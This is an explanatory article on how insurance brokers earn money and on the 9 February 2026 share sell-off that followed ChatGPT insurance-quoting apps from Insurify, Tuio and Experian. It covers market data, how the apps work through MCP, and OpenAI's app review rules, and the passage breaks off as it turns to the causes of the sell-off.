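# The insurance broker share sell-off of 9 February 2026 and the Insurify ChatGPT app

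## What do insurance brokers do, and how are they paid?

On 9 February 2026, shares in the world's largest insurance brokers fell sharply. Willis Towers Watson (WTW) lost 12%, its worst day since November 2008. Press reports tied the fall to a new app from Insurify, an American online insurance agent, that let people compare car insurance prices inside OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The brokers earn most of their money from businesses rather than motorists, so to understand the sell-off, readers need to know what brokers sell and who pays them.

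### Insurers, brokers, agents and comparison sites

An insurer, which Americans often call a carrier, takes on a risk in return for a premium and pays the claims. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to accept a risk, and at what price. A broker finds and arranges cover for a client in return for a commission or a fee, but does not pay the claim if, for example, a hurricane destroys the client's warehouse. WTW describes itself as an intermediary in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual filing with the US securities regulator, and states that it does not underwrite risks for its own account.

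An agent sells on behalf of insurers. Some agents are tied to a single insurer. Independent agents hold contracts with several, so their work is close to a broker's, and American market statistics usually count the two together. Independent agents and brokers together wrote 87.7% of US premiums in commercial lines (insurance bought by businesses) in 2025, according to *The broker is not going anywhere* (Lucas, 2026). Personal lines (insurance that individuals buy for their cars and homes) are sold through more channels, because a motorist can easily buy directly from an insurer's website.

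A price comparison site shows several insurers' prices for the same customer side by side. The insurer usually pays the site for a sale or a referral. Shah points out in *AI for insurance brokers and platforms* that Europeans have used such sites for about 20 years and still buy insurance through other channels too. Shah cites figures from JDC Group, a German insurance platform and a client of Shah's firm, Edison: tied agents account for 38% of the insurance market, brokers 25%, direct sales 12%, platforms 10% and other channels 15%.

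### A car policy and a property programme

A driver who has just bought a used car gives an agent or a comparison site an address, the car's model and some driving history. A few details are enough for a rate estimate, an approximate price that no insurer has to honour. A bindable quote, the price at which an insurer will issue the policy if the details are correct, requires more information. German car insurers ask for about 60 pieces of information, according to Shah. The driver picks a quote and pays, and the insurer issues a standard policy without negotiating the wording.

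After that the middleman has little to do, since its contribution is mostly the search. An agent may change the car on the policy or explain a bill, but a driver who has a crash generally deals with the insurer's claims department. At renewal the insurer sends a new price, and the driver can accept it or search the comparison site again. If the driver accepts, an agent typically earns commission again.

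Suppose a manufacturer owns forty plants in a dozen countries. Its broker starts work months before the current cover runs out, collecting details of each site's value, construction and fire protection, along with records of past losses. Insurers will use this information to price the new cover, so its quality matters. WTW sells several services for this stage, including computer models of natural hazards and on-site advice on preventing losses.

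The next decision is how much risk to insure. The manufacturer might bear the first few million dollars of any loss itself, or pass that part to a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Such advice can reduce the premium, and with it any commission. The broker then divides the remaining risk into layers, finds insurers to take a share of each, and negotiates price and wording with them. WTW places business with about 2,500 insurers, and a large programme may need many of them, since few would want to carry a billion-dollar loss alone. A clause on flood damage, or on how long the policy pays for lost production, can matter more to the client than a few percent off the premium.

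Once the cover is in force, the broker adds newly bought plants to it and, after a fire, helps the client document the loss and pursue the claim. WTW lists risk engineering, contract reviews, analysis of policy wording and claims management among the services its natural resources practice offers to oil, mining and power companies. At renewal, the broker repeats most of this work with new values, an updated loss record and insurers who may now see the risk differently.

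### Commission and fees

Commission is a percentage of the premium. edgar.tools' *NOTE 2 Revenues*, a copy of the revenue note in the accounts of the American broker Brown & Brown, breaks the premium down further. It depends on the rate that insurers charge and on the number of "exposure units", such as the value of a client's property or the size of its payroll. For a property policy, then:

broker's revenue = insured value × premium rate × commission rate

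If the manufacturer insures $500 million of property at a premium rate of 0.20% of value, the premium is $1 million, and a broker on a 10% commission earns $100,000. These figures are illustrative; actual commission rates vary with the type of cover, the insurer and the broker's role. If insurers cut premium rates by a tenth the following year, to 0.18%, the premium falls to $900,000 and the broker's revenue to $90,000, for the same plants and the same work. If the insured value had also grown by 5%, to $525 million, the broker would earn $94,500, still less than the year before.

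Profit falls by a larger percentage than revenue because a broker's main cost is its staff. Marsh, the largest broker, had an operating margin of just under 27% in its risk and insurance segment, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. At that margin, the $100,000 account costs about $73,000 to serve and leaves $27,000 in profit. If commission fell by $10,000 and costs stayed the same, profit would fall by more than a third.

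Large clients often pay their broker an agreed fee instead, such as $100,000 for the year's work, which doesn't change with premium rates unless they renegotiate it. Insurers also pay brokers supplemental commissions, which reward growth or volume, and contingent commissions, which depend mainly on how profitable the business turns out to be for the insurer. Brokers also earn interest on premiums and claims money that passes through their accounts.

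Brown & Brown's revenue in 2025 was $5,902 million. Base commissions made up $3,941 million of that, or about two thirds, and fees made up $1,278 million. Supplemental and contingent commissions together came to $461 million. Arthur J. Gallagher, a larger American rival, gets a somewhat larger share of its revenue from fees. *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Segments Disclosure*, from edgar.tools, shows $8,024 million of commissions and $4,195 million of fees in total revenue of $13,942 million. More than a third of those fees came from handling claims.

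A broker acts for the insurance buyer, but much of its income comes through the insurer. Marsh acknowledges that regulators scrutinise brokers' pay partly because of possible conflicts of interest. Apart from ordinary commissions and fees, payments from insurers made up about 7% of revenue at Marsh Risk, its insurance broking business.

### Soft markets and organic growth

Insurance prices move in cycles. Premium rates rise in a hard market, which raises brokers' commissions even if they win no new clients, and fall in a soft market, when insurers compete hard. By the start of 2026 the market had softened, to the brokers' disadvantage. In Brown & Brown's *2025 Annual Report*, chief executive Powell Brown reports "meaningful declines" during the year in rates for property exposed to catastrophes. These declines hurt the firm's growth but saved customers money after four years of rising premiums.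 Marsh also says that falling premium rates held down its 2025 revenue. *Stock Shock*, Divine's article on the sell-off, reports that Wolfe Research analyst Tracy Dolin-Benguigui expects a soft market that may last for a while.

Total revenue can hide this, because the large brokers constantly buy smaller ones. Investors therefore watch organic growth, which is revenue growth excluding the effects of acquisitions and currency changes. A broker with a thousand accounts like the manufacturer's would have $100 million of revenue. If rates fell by a tenth, it would lose $10 million. If new clients then brought in $6 million and the broker bought a competitor with $20 million of revenue, its total revenue would rise 16% to $116 million, but its organic growth would be minus 4%.

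On 26 January 2026, two weeks before the sell-off, Brown & Brown (2026) announced that fourth-quarter revenue had risen 35.7% while organic revenue had fallen 2.8%. For all of 2025, when the firm made the largest acquisition in its history, revenue rose 22.8% and organic revenue rose 2.8%. Gallagher reported fourth-quarter revenue growth of more than 30% and organic growth of 5%. Marsh's revenue rose 10% in 2025, or 4% on what it calls an underlying basis. The gap was widest in the American and Canadian part of Marsh Risk, where the purchase of the broker McGriff raised growth from 3% to 21%.

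Selling a business distorts the total in the other direction. WTW's benefits and consulting segment shrank by 11% in the fourth quarter because WTW had sold its subsidiary TRANZACT. Excluding the effect of the sale, the segment grew 6%, according to Insurance Business's article *WTW posts mixed results as rivals show varied growth momentum*.

Firms define organic growth slightly differently. Aon (2026) also excludes the interest it earns on clients' money. Fourth-quarter revenue in its commercial broking business rose 7%; Aon subtracted two points for currency movements and added one for disposals and other items to get organic growth of 6%. For the full year, Insurance Journal (2026) gives Aon's total growth as 9% and its organic growth as 6%, the same as in 2024.

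### The five large brokers

Marsh, Aon, Gallagher, WTW and Brown & Brown all place insurance for businesses, but in 2025 they depended on it to very different degrees.

| Broker | 2025 revenue | Insurance and reinsurance broking | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | $27.0bn | Marsh Risk 54%, reinsurance 10% | Health, pensions and careers 23%, management consulting 13% |
| Aon | $17.2bn | Commercial risk 49%, reinsurance 16% | Health 22%, wealth 12% |
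| Gallagher | $13.9bn | Brokerage 87%, including some consulting | Claims handling 13% |
| WTW | $9.7bn | Risk and broking 45% | Health, wealth and career 55% |
| Brown & Brown | $5.9bn | Retail 58%, specialty distribution 41% | Under 2%, mostly investment income |

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves, and Marsh and Aon both run large businesses that arrange it. Marsh, which dropped the name Marsh McLennan in January 2026, also owns the benefits and pensions consultancy Mercer and the management consultancy Oliver Wyman. Aon's health business advises employers on medical and other staff benefits, and its wealth business deals with pensions and investments. The Aon revenue shares come from edgar.tools' *Aon plc Revenue Disclosure*.

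Gallagher concentrates on mid-sized companies, according to Morningstar's *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co*, and settles claims for firms that insure themselves. Brown & Brown earns about 86% of its revenue in the United States, the highest share of the five. Its retail arm deals with insurance buyers, while its specialty arm arranges cover for unusual risks and runs insurance programmes for particular trades, often through other agents.

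WTW's shares fell the furthest in February, but broking for businesses brings in less than half of its total revenue, which edgar.tools' *Willis Towers Watson PLC* puts at $9.71 billion. The rest comes from employee benefits, pensions, investment advice, pay consulting and a marketplace where Americans compare private health plans under Medicare, the public scheme for older people. Its brokers place more than $34 billion of premiums a year, and its clients include about 93% of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies.

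Broking and consulting overlap more than the table shows. An adviser who helps an employer choose a medical plan often earns commission from the insurer that wins the contract, and Mercer's health business is usually paid this way. Marsh Risk also sells some employee benefits.

None of the five firms lists personal lines separately in its segment figures, and they are mostly a minor part of their business. Marsh serves wealthy individuals and their family offices, and sells some cover through corporate sponsors to the sponsors' customers. Brown & Brown's wholesale businesses place both personal and commercial risks that ordinary insurers tend to refuse, according to edgar.tools' *BROWN & BROWN, INC. Segments Disclosure*. Gallagher told investors in March 2026 that it had identified $500 million of premiums in personal lines and the smallest commercial policies, according to Dolin-Benguigui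 in Divine. Gallagher keeps only a commission on those premiums.

### Disintermediation

Disintermediation means that buyers and sellers deal directly, so the middleman loses the sale. Brokers knew this danger long before chatbots, because a company that sets up a captive or buys straight from an insurer already does without some of a broker's services. Marsh's annual report, whose letter to shareholders is dated 9 February 2026, lists disintermediation as a risk and names insurers, technology companies and start-ups using AI as possible sources of it. The worry that day was that a chatbot could take over the middleman's part of the transaction. A customer who can describe a car to ChatGPT and see prices from several insurers has less reason to ring an agent. If software can do that for a car, it might later do it for a shop's liability policy, and eventually for a factory. An AI agent (an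 AI system that carries out tasks for its user) could collect the data, approach insurers and look for a cheaper policy at every renewal. Insurers could then keep the commission, use it to cut their prices, or pay it to the chatbot's owner.

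## What happened to insurance shares on 9 February 2026?

Insurance shares fell on Monday 9 February after Insurify announced its ChatGPT app that morning, while the wider US market rose. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, gained 0.5%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed at a record high. The S&P 500 Insurance index, which covers the insurers and brokers among those companies, fell 3.9%, its biggest drop since October 2025.

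### Closing prices

The table includes two smaller companies alongside the five large brokers. Ryan Specialty arranges cover for unusual risks, mostly on behalf of other brokers, and Goosehead is an agency that mainly sells insurance to individuals. The MarshBerry index tracks listed brokers as a group.

| Share or index | Change on 9 February | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Goosehead | −13.2% | $57.45 |
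| WTW | −12.1% | $290.09 |
| Gallagher | −9.9% | $217.79 |
| Aon | −9.3% | $310.34 |
| Ryan Specialty | −7.9% | $43.78 |
| Marsh | −7.5% | $171.14 |
| Brown & Brown | −6.9% | $68.67 |
| MarshBerry Broker Composite Index | −8.9% | |
| S&P 500 Insurance index | −3.9% | |
| S&P 500 | +0.5% | 6,964.82 |

Gallagher fell 9.85%, from $241.58 at the close on Friday 6 February to $217.79 on Monday. *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026) also reports falls of 9.9% for Gallagher and 9.3% for Aon, but Divine swaps the two figures. Hughes correctly calls WTW the worst performer in the S&P 500 Insurance index, since Goosehead fell further but is too small to be in the index.

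About 2.0 million WTW shares changed hands, more than three times the average of the previous 50 days, according to Dow Jones' *Willis Towers Watson PLC Stock Slides 12.1%, Underperforms Peers* (2026). Volumes at Gallagher and Brown & Brown were nearly double their averages. An hour before the close, WTW was down 12.3% and Gallagher 9.2%. WTW then regained a few cents, while Gallagher slipped further.

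Some of these shares had been falling for months. On the Friday before the sell-off, Brown & Brown was already 41% below its high of the previous April, and Gallagher was 31% below its high of the previous June. WTW was only 6% below its peak. After Monday's losses, Brown & Brown was 45% below its high, Gallagher 38% and WTW 18%.

### The comparison with 2008

WTW's 12% fall was its largest in one day since November 2008, when the company was called Willis Group Holdings. It became Willis Towers Watson in January 2016, when it merged with the consultancy Towers Watson.

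PBS (2008) reported that on 20 November 2008, during the financial crisis, the S&P 500 fell 6.7% to about 752 and shares in the bank Citigroup dropped below $5 for the first time in 15 years. That left the index at its lowest level since 1997 and almost 52% below its October 2007 record. All ten of its main industry groups lost at least 3% that day, according to Trading Economics' *S&P at the Lowest Level Since 1997*.

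Insurers were in particular trouble because investors feared they held bad assets. On 19 November the life insurer Lincoln National lost 40% and Hartford Financial 29%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks hit new lows as fear rises*. Willis had separately reported a 46% drop in third-quarter profit and cut its forecast for the year, and its shares fell 18% during trading that day, according to The Royal Gazette's *Willis shares plummet after profits decline 46%*.

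WTW's shares lost 12% on 9 February 2026 while the overall market rose, so almost all of the fall was specific to WTW and its industry. The same was true of Gallagher. Its fall was the largest since 18 March 2020, when it lost 15.2% during the market crash at the start of the pandemic, according to Dow Jones' *Arthur J. Gallagher Down Over 9%, on Pace for Largest Percent Decrease* (2026). Aon's shares had fallen by 9% or more on only nine other days in 25 years, according to E*TRADE's *Disruption vs. interruption* (2026).

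### How much of the 3.9% came from brokers?

Most members of the S&P 500 Insurance index are insurers, so a 3.9% fall could mean that brokers fell a lot and insurers hardly at all, or that both fell. The weights of the companies settle the question. Larger companies count for more in the index, and each one's effect on it is:

points added or lost = weight in the index × change in share price

The weights below come from Stock Alarm's *State Street Financial Select Sector SPDR ETF*, which lists the holdings of a fund that tracks the financial companies in the S&P 500. The fund held 23 insurers and brokers, which together made up 13.88% of its value. Marsh, for example, made up 1.24% of the fund, or about 8.9% of the insurance part.

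| Company | Weight among insurance shares | Change on 9 February | Effect on the index, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 8.9% | −7.5% | −0.67 |
| Aon | 7.1% | −9.3% | −0.65 |
| Gallagher | 5.8% | −9.9% | −0.57 |
| WTW | 2.9% | −12.1% | −0.35 |
| Brown & Brown | 2.1% | −6.9% | −0.14 |
| Five brokers together | 26.7% | −8.9% | −2.4 |
| The other 18 companies | 73.3% | about −2% | −1.5 |

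The five brokers made up little more than a quarter of the index but caused about three fifths of its fall. WTW, which got the headlines, took only a third of a point off the index because it is one of the smaller members. Marsh fell much less in percentage terms but took nearly twice as much off the index.

These estimates are probably fairly close, but the weights date from early March, and share prices had moved by then. In a similar index of American insurance shares, MSCI (2026) gives brokers a weight of 25.6% at the end of March.

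Insurers fell too, by about 2% on average (last row of the table), on a day when the wider market rose. Progressive, a car insurer and the largest of the 18 companies in the index, fell only 0.4%. Since it accounts for about 12% of the index, the other 17 must have lost nearer 2.4% on average. The life insurer MetLife lost 0.1%, but Aflac, which sells health and life cover, lost 3.4%, according to Dow Jones' *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Stock Falls 9.8%, Underperforms Peers* (2026). Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reported that an hour before the close Travelers was down 2.9% and Allstate 3.9%, both at their lowest prices of the day.

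Some of the weakness in car insurers' shares began before Monday. Allstate fell 3.6% and Progressive 2.5% the previous Friday, according to closing prices in Carrier Management (2026).

### The fall spreads abroad on 10 February

Australian shares were among the first to react on Tuesday. The brokers Steadfast and AUB fell 9.5% and 6.1%. Australian insurers fell more than American insurers had, with Insurance Australia Group down 6.2%, Suncorp 4.2% and QBE 3.4%, according to Market Matters' *Insurance stocks*.

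Shares in European insurers fell less. The insurance part of the STOXX 600, an index of 600 European companies, was down as much as 1.9% early in the morning, according to Reuters' *European insurer stocks slide after US brokers selloff on AI concerns*. By mid-afternoon in London the loss had narrowed to 1.3%, still the worst of any sector in Europe, while the STOXX 600 was flat. The London insurer Hiscox was down 3.7% at that point, according to *European insurer stocks slide after AI concerns hit US rivals* (Masoni and Raitano, 2026). Mapfre of Spain, AXA of France and the British insurers Admiral and Aviva were down between 1.6% and 3%.

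British price comparison sites fared much worse than British insurers. *AI disruption fears hit shares in Moneysupermarket and GoCompare* (Coatsworth, 2026) reports that shares in Mony Group, which owns Moneysupermarket, fell by as much as 13%, to their lowest level in 13 years. That is a bigger percentage fall than WTW's. Future, which owns GoCompare, lost between 3% and 4%.

Admiral's shares had already had a similar fall in January. According to Coatsworth, the insurer lost £1.3 billion of market value in five days after Lemonade, an American online insurer, launched cover for fully self-driving cars.

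### The rest of the week

In New York, the S&P 500 Insurance index opened about 0.9% higher on Tuesday, and the big brokers recovered part of their losses in early trading. Aon finished the day higher, but WTW and Gallagher did not.

Goosehead kept falling, and by Wednesday its shares were at $49.20, about 25% below their price before the sell-off. Alpert, in *The Latest AI Selloff*, suggests that commercial brokers suffered least that week and that brokers with personal lines, such as Goosehead and Brown & Brown, suffered most. Goosehead fits that account well, but Brown & Brown fell less on Monday than either Marsh or Ryan Specialty, both of which Alpert counts as commercial brokers.

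The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on Thursday 12 February as investors sold companies they thought AI might harm (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again as Wall Street searches for next*). But several of the insurance shares that fell on Monday rose that day. Goosehead gained 5.8%, Brown & Brown 3.8% and Ryan Specialty 3.1%, according to Insurance Journal, while Lemonade lost 9.5%. Brown & Brown was still down 5.7% from its 6 February close, Ryan Specialty 6.6% and Goosehead 21%.

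Ross (2026) reports that the S&P 500 US Insurance Brokers Index lost 10.7% in the week to that Thursday's close, while the wider US insurance index lost 1.3%. If brokers made up about 27% of the wider index, the insurers that made up the rest had recovered by then, gaining about 2% on average over the same period.

However, Ross's figures for individual companies look odd. Ross has Gallagher down 17.9%, WTW 10.9%, Aon 10.1%, Marsh 7.9% and Brown & Brown 3.6%. The Brown & Brown figure does not match the 5.7% fall calculated from closing prices. If Gallagher had lost 17.9% since 6 February, its shares would have been at about $198 on the Thursday, about 9% below Monday's close.

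The 17.9% fall was most likely measured from a week earlier, 30 January, when Gallagher closed at $249.37. That would put the later price at about $205, 15% below the close on 6 February. Gallagher would still have done worst of the five over the two weeks, but it had lost about 3% before Monday 9 February. The index figures may also be measured from 30 January. Ross reports a 1.5% fall in the S&P 500, compared with 1.4% based on closing prices from 6 February. The difference is tiny, but the 10.7% may include some losses from before the sell-off.

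Among the insurers, Progressive closed at $204.53 on Friday 13 February, about 1% higher than a week before. Travelers closed at $294.21, according to Dow Jones' *Travelers Cos. Inc. Stock Outperforms Competitors Despite Losses On The Day*. That was about 2% lower than on 6 February, when it reached its highest price in a year.

By then brokers were one of several groups whose shares were falling. Financial shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.8% over the week and bank shares about 7%, according to Reuters' *BUZZ-US stocks weekly*. Shares in the investment firms Charles Schwab and Raymond James fell after the start-up Altruist launched an AI tool for tax planning. Shares in CBRE, which manages and leases commercial property, fell 16% even though it forecast a higher annual profit than analysts had expected.

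## What could the Insurify app do?

The app that Insurify announced on 9 February gave drivers rate estimates inside ChatGPT but did not sell policies. Drivers had to go to Insurify's website for a bindable quote.

Insurify is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its founders, Snejina Zacharia and Giorgos Zacharia, are its co-chief executives. It began operating in 2016 and is a licensed agent in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Its website works much like a price comparison site and covers car, home, renters and pet insurance. Insurify says in its guide to the app that it earns an agent's commission only if the reader buys a policy based on its quotes. Insurify is therefore a middleman too, and the app was a new way for it to find customers.

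### Shopping with the February version

A user first opened ChatGPT's app directory, found Insurify and selected "Connect". In a new conversation, the user then typed "@Insurify" followed by a request and a few personal details. In one of the guide's sample requests, someone in Phoenix who drives a 2016 Honda CR-V asks what cover will cost. In another, a 32-year-old with a clean driving record asks for the best rates in Atlanta. In a third, the user asks whether Allstate or Liberty Mutual is better in Texas.

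The app showed rate estimates from several insurers side by side. The estimates reflected the driver's location, car, age, credit history, driving record and choice of cover, and became more accurate as the user supplied more details. The app could also show customers' opinions of each insurer, based on more than 70,000 reviews that Insurify had collected.

According to the launch announcement, reproduced in Motive Partners' *Insurify Launches Industry-First ChatGPT Insurance Comparison App* (2026), the app drew on a database of more than 196 million car insurance quotes. An estimate therefore seems to have reflected what insurers had charged similar drivers. If an insurer had just raised its rates in Phoenix, the estimate for a driver there could be too low.

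Insurify advertised "personalized car insurance quotes" in ChatGPT's directory but called the same figures "quote estimates" in its guide. No insurer had agreed to any of them. To get a bindable quote, the driver had to continue to Insurify's website and give the remaining details. The driver could then see the final offers and buy a policy through Insurify's agency. Insurify promised that the app would store nothing from the chat unless the user continued to the website.

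### How ChatGPT gets a price from Insurify

ChatGPT gets the prices from a server that Insurify runs. The two communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and software. Anthropic, the developer of the rival chatbot Claude, introduced MCP in November 2024. OpenAI built its Apps SDK, the toolkit for companies that make ChatGPT apps, on MCP.

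OpenAI's *What is MCP?* describes the exchange. The app's server gives ChatGPT a list of tools, which are operations the server can carry out, and the information each one needs. An insurance app might have one tool for price estimates and another for customer reviews. When the driver in Phoenix asks what cover will cost, the language model selects the price tool and enters the car, a 2016 Honda CR-V, and its location. Insurify's server looks up the prices and returns them as labelled data. It can also return a display for the chat window, such as a row of price cards.

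The data then stays in the conversation. If the driver asks which of the three cheapest companies has the best reviews, ChatGPT can use the figures it already has or call another tool. It might still misinterpret the question and fill in a field incorrectly, but the prices come from Insurify's database, so ChatGPT does not have to estimate them from web pages or its training.

The same connection could have provided live quotes, which Insurify's website already gets directly from insurers' systems. Giorgos Zacharia told Insurance Journal that the company had held them back from the app over concerns about privacy and the security of personal information. Unlike an estimate for a 32-year-old in Atlanta, a bindable quote requires details that identify the driver.

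OpenAI's rules also limited the personal information that apps could collect. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Apps SDK* documentation in April 2026, an app could ask only for the minimum information its task required. It could not collect payment card data or government identifiers such as social security numbers, and it was not supposed to ask for a user's precise location, including an address.

### The Tuio and Experian apps

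Tuio, a Spanish online home insurance company, announced its own ChatGPT app on the same day as Insurify. WaniWani, a start-up that helps insurance companies sell through AI services, supplied the technology for Tuio's app. Tuio's founders in 2021 included Juan García and Asís Pardo, according to Araullo (2026) in *OpenAI greenlights insurance quotes within ChatGPT*.

The announcement of Tuio's app went further than Insurify's, promising an accurate, personalised quote from a regulated insurer in real time, with purchases inside the chat to follow soon. Carrier Management found that the app's entry in the ChatGPT directory offered only a "non-binding policy outline" and a price estimate, and sent users to Tuio's own site for an official quote or a policy. A user could describe a 75-square-metre rental flat in Madrid, see a price, change the cover and ask what particular clauses meant.

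Purchases inside the chat did not follow quickly. In late May, *Tuio* (2026), an entry in App Tracker's independent catalogue of ChatGPT apps, still described a service that estimated prices for users in Spain and let them continue on Tuio's site.

Experian, the credit-reporting company, launched a car insurance app for Americans on 12 February. It needed less information than Insurify's, since a user could enter a five-digit ZIP code and see estimated rates for that area from a network of more than 37 insurers. These estimates were rougher, because a new driver and a careful 50-year-old in the same ZIP code pay very different premiums. To get a personal quote, users had to continue on Experian's website. Experian (2026) said it planned to let customers move towards bindable cover within ChatGPT over time.

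| February 2026 | Insurify | Tuio | Experian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Car insurance in the US | Home insurance in Spain | Car insurance in the US |
| Information for a first price | Location, car, age, credit and driving history | Details of the home | ZIP code |
| Whose prices it showed | Several insurers' | Tuio's own | Those of a network of 37 or more insurers |
| Price in the chat | Rate estimate | Rate estimate | Rate estimate |
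| Where to get a bindable quote | Insurify's website | Tuio's website | Experian's website |

Americans had been able to compare car insurance on Insurify's website for years. Ross quotes a note in which Ross Broadfoot, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, pointed out that British comparison sites had shown prices customers could act on since that market began, and that they could build their own AI tools.

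### Which app was first?

Insurify called its product the insurance industry's first ChatGPT app and one of the first 100 apps in OpenAI's directory. Tuio and WaniWani said theirs was the first from an insurance provider. Both claims can be true, because Insurify is an agent and Tuio sells its own policies.

OpenAI also seems to have approved Insurify's app before Tuio's. In its announcement, reprinted in Insurance Edge's *OpenAI Approves First AI App by an Insurer on ChatGPT*, Tuio acknowledges that OpenAI had approved Insurify's app the week before. Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026) dates the first news of the Insurify app to 3 February, which fits. FinTech Global's *Tuio and WaniWani bring real-time home insurance quoting to ChatGPT* places Insurify's approval shortly after Tuio's, but this looks like a mistake, because the article relies on an earlier report in which Insurify's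 approval came "last week". Carrier Management could not get a statement from OpenAI on which app was first.

Tuio may not be an insurer in the strict sense, despite its claim to be the first insurer. Carrier Management noticed that Tuio's website refers to two Tuio companies. One is a licensed insurance distributor. The other is a managing general agent, a firm that issues policies on an insurer's behalf, and has an agreement with Allianz Direct. If Allianz Direct bears the risk and pays the claims, then it is the insurer rather than Tuio.

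### What OpenAI's approval meant

OpenAI's approval of the Insurify app resembled the check that Apple carries out before it lets an app into its store, although several headlines that day said OpenAI had "approved" or "greenlit" insurance in ChatGPT. OpenAI had opened its app directory to outside developers on 17 December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), a developer had to supply the technical details of its MCP server, testing instructions, a directory description, a list of countries where the app would be available and a privacy policy. Apps that met OpenAI's quality and safety standards could then appear in the directory.

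OpenAI's reviewers checked whether the app worked reliably, whether its description was accurate and whether it asked for too much data. The published rules include no test of whether an insurance price is competitive or a policy suitable. They forbid developers to suggest that OpenAI made or endorsed their apps, and Experian's announcement includes a disclaimer to that effect. OpenAI later added a separate "OpenAI Verified" badge for selected developers' plugins, which it reviews for quality, reliability and usefulness.

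One quotation made OpenAI look much more involved than this. It begins "For the first time, an insurance provider can distribute its products" and describes ChatGPT as a place where hundreds of millions of insurance buyers already do their research. Divine presents it as a boast by OpenAI. InsurTech Insights' *OpenAI Approves First Insurer-Built AI App on ChatGPT* also attributes it to OpenAI, as does FinTech Global, which cites InsurTech Insights.

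The sentence almost certainly came from Tuio and WaniWani. It appears word for word, without attribution to OpenAI, in the announcement that Insurance Edge published. *OpenAI approves insurer-built AI app on ChatGPT* (Wells, 2026) credits other passages from the same text to Tuio. The rest of the announcement would also be strange coming from OpenAI, because it uses WaniWani's data, promotes WaniWani's forthcoming apps for other customers, and tells insurers that similar apps already work in Anthropic's Claude.

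The mistake matters because OpenAI controls ChatGPT and could promote insurance heavily to its users. Investors who thought the quotation came from OpenAI could reasonably have believed that OpenAI had started to do so. Tuio wanted customers and WaniWani wanted to sell its technology to more insurers, so both had a reason to make the launch sound important.

### Getting ChatGPT to use the app

When OpenAI introduced apps in October 2025, it promised in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) that ChatGPT would suggest one "at the right time". This could be very valuable to an insurance agent, because a driver who complained to ChatGPT about an expensive renewal might see an offer to compare prices without ever having heard of Insurify.

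Users mostly had to find the app themselves. In December OpenAI was still experimenting with app suggestions, and users normally started an app by typing its name after an "@" or picking it from a menu. Raphaël Vullierme, a co-founder of WaniWani, told Divine on 23 March that the suggestions were "not working very well". His company depends on such apps, which makes his criticism more credible. Insurify could not fix this by writing a description that steered ChatGPT towards its app, because OpenAI's rules prohibit that.

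So a driver who just asked ChatGPT how to get cheaper car insurance would probably have received general advice. The app's most likely users were people who had already heard of Insurify or had browsed the directory.

This had improved somewhat by late November 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically uses a person's installed plugins when they are relevant. It may also suggest others during a conversation, but the user still has to install them before using them.

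### Other insurance apps by June

Giorgos Zacharia predicted in February that other brokers would build their own versions, and by June several companies had. Rosanes (2026), in *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers*, reports that Liberty Mutual was the first major American insurer to offer a quoting app in ChatGPT. The app launched in seven states, and Liberty Mutual planned to reach more than 40 by the end of the year. Simply Business launched an app for small firms in the United States and Britain, which brought commercial insurance into ChatGPT. The app gave only indicative prices before sending owners to the company's own site.

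The French broker APRIL went further with its APRIL Moto app. It collected details of the vehicle, the user's circumstances and the cover wanted, then used APRIL's pricing systems to return a quote based on real underwriting conditions. The user could buy the policy in the same process. APRIL therefore offered real quotes in ChatGPT at least two months before Insurify did, though its app did not compare many American insurers as Insurify's did.

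### The August 2026 upgrade

Insurify (2026) announced a major upgrade on 19 August. OpenAI had turned ChatGPT's app directory into a directory of "plugins" in July, according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins*, and Insurify had since begun to call its app a plugin.

The upgrade added live quotes to the chat. Users answered questions about their household's drivers and cars and the cover they needed, and the plugin returned current prices, policy details and payment schedules. They could ask how much cover to buy, or how long an insurance card would take to arrive, without losing the quotes. After choosing a quote, they bought the policy on the insurer's website or through Insurify's agency, depending on the insurer.

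Market Realist's *Can You Actually Buy Car Insurance Through AI?* (2026) describes a test of the new version on 20 August. The tester entered details of the vehicle, driving history, address, previous insurance and desired coverage limits, and the plugin showed quotes after the tester consented. The tester could compare six-month and twelve-month policies, including the down payment and instalments for each and how much each would pay for injuries and property damage. The chosen insurer's website then opened with the driver's details filled in, and the tester was able to buy the policy there. Insurify did not ask for a phone number, and the tester received no unwanted calls or messages afterwards.

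The article is promotional in tone and calls Insurify's plugin the only one that offers American drivers a comparison in ChatGPT, although Experian had launched its app in February. But the article's account of the purchase agrees with Insurify's own. The big change from February was that drivers could do nearly all of their shopping in the chat. They still had to leave to pay, because OpenAI's rules required plugins to send buyers to an outside website to check out.

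It is less clear how Insurify overcame the privacy concerns that Zacharia had raised. Its announcement calls the new quotes secure but gives no details. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* still told developers in November not to request precise locations such as addresses, yet the tester had to give an address. OpenAI may interpret the rule as a ban on tracking where users are, which would still allow developers to ask where a car is kept.

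At first, the app offered live quotes in only 11 states: Arizona, Kentucky, Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Ohio, Rhode Island, Utah, Vermont and Wisconsin. Roughly one in seven Americans lives in these states, which don't include the four most populous: California, Texas, Florida and New York. Drivers in the other 39 states could still get quotes on Insurify's website.

Insurify planned to bring the upgraded plugin to more than 40 states by the end of 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a figure higher than the original 11 states. It may have added states without announcing them, but it would have needed about 30 more to reach its target.

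## Why did a car insurance app move the shares of commercial brokers?

Insurify's app compared car insurance, and the big brokers sell very little of it. Insurify dates the app's launch to Tuesday 3 February, six days before the brokers' shares fell on Monday 9 February. Other possible causes of the sell-off are the announcement of Tuio's app on the same day, lingering fear of AI tools that Anthropic had released ten days earlier, and the brokers' slowing growth.

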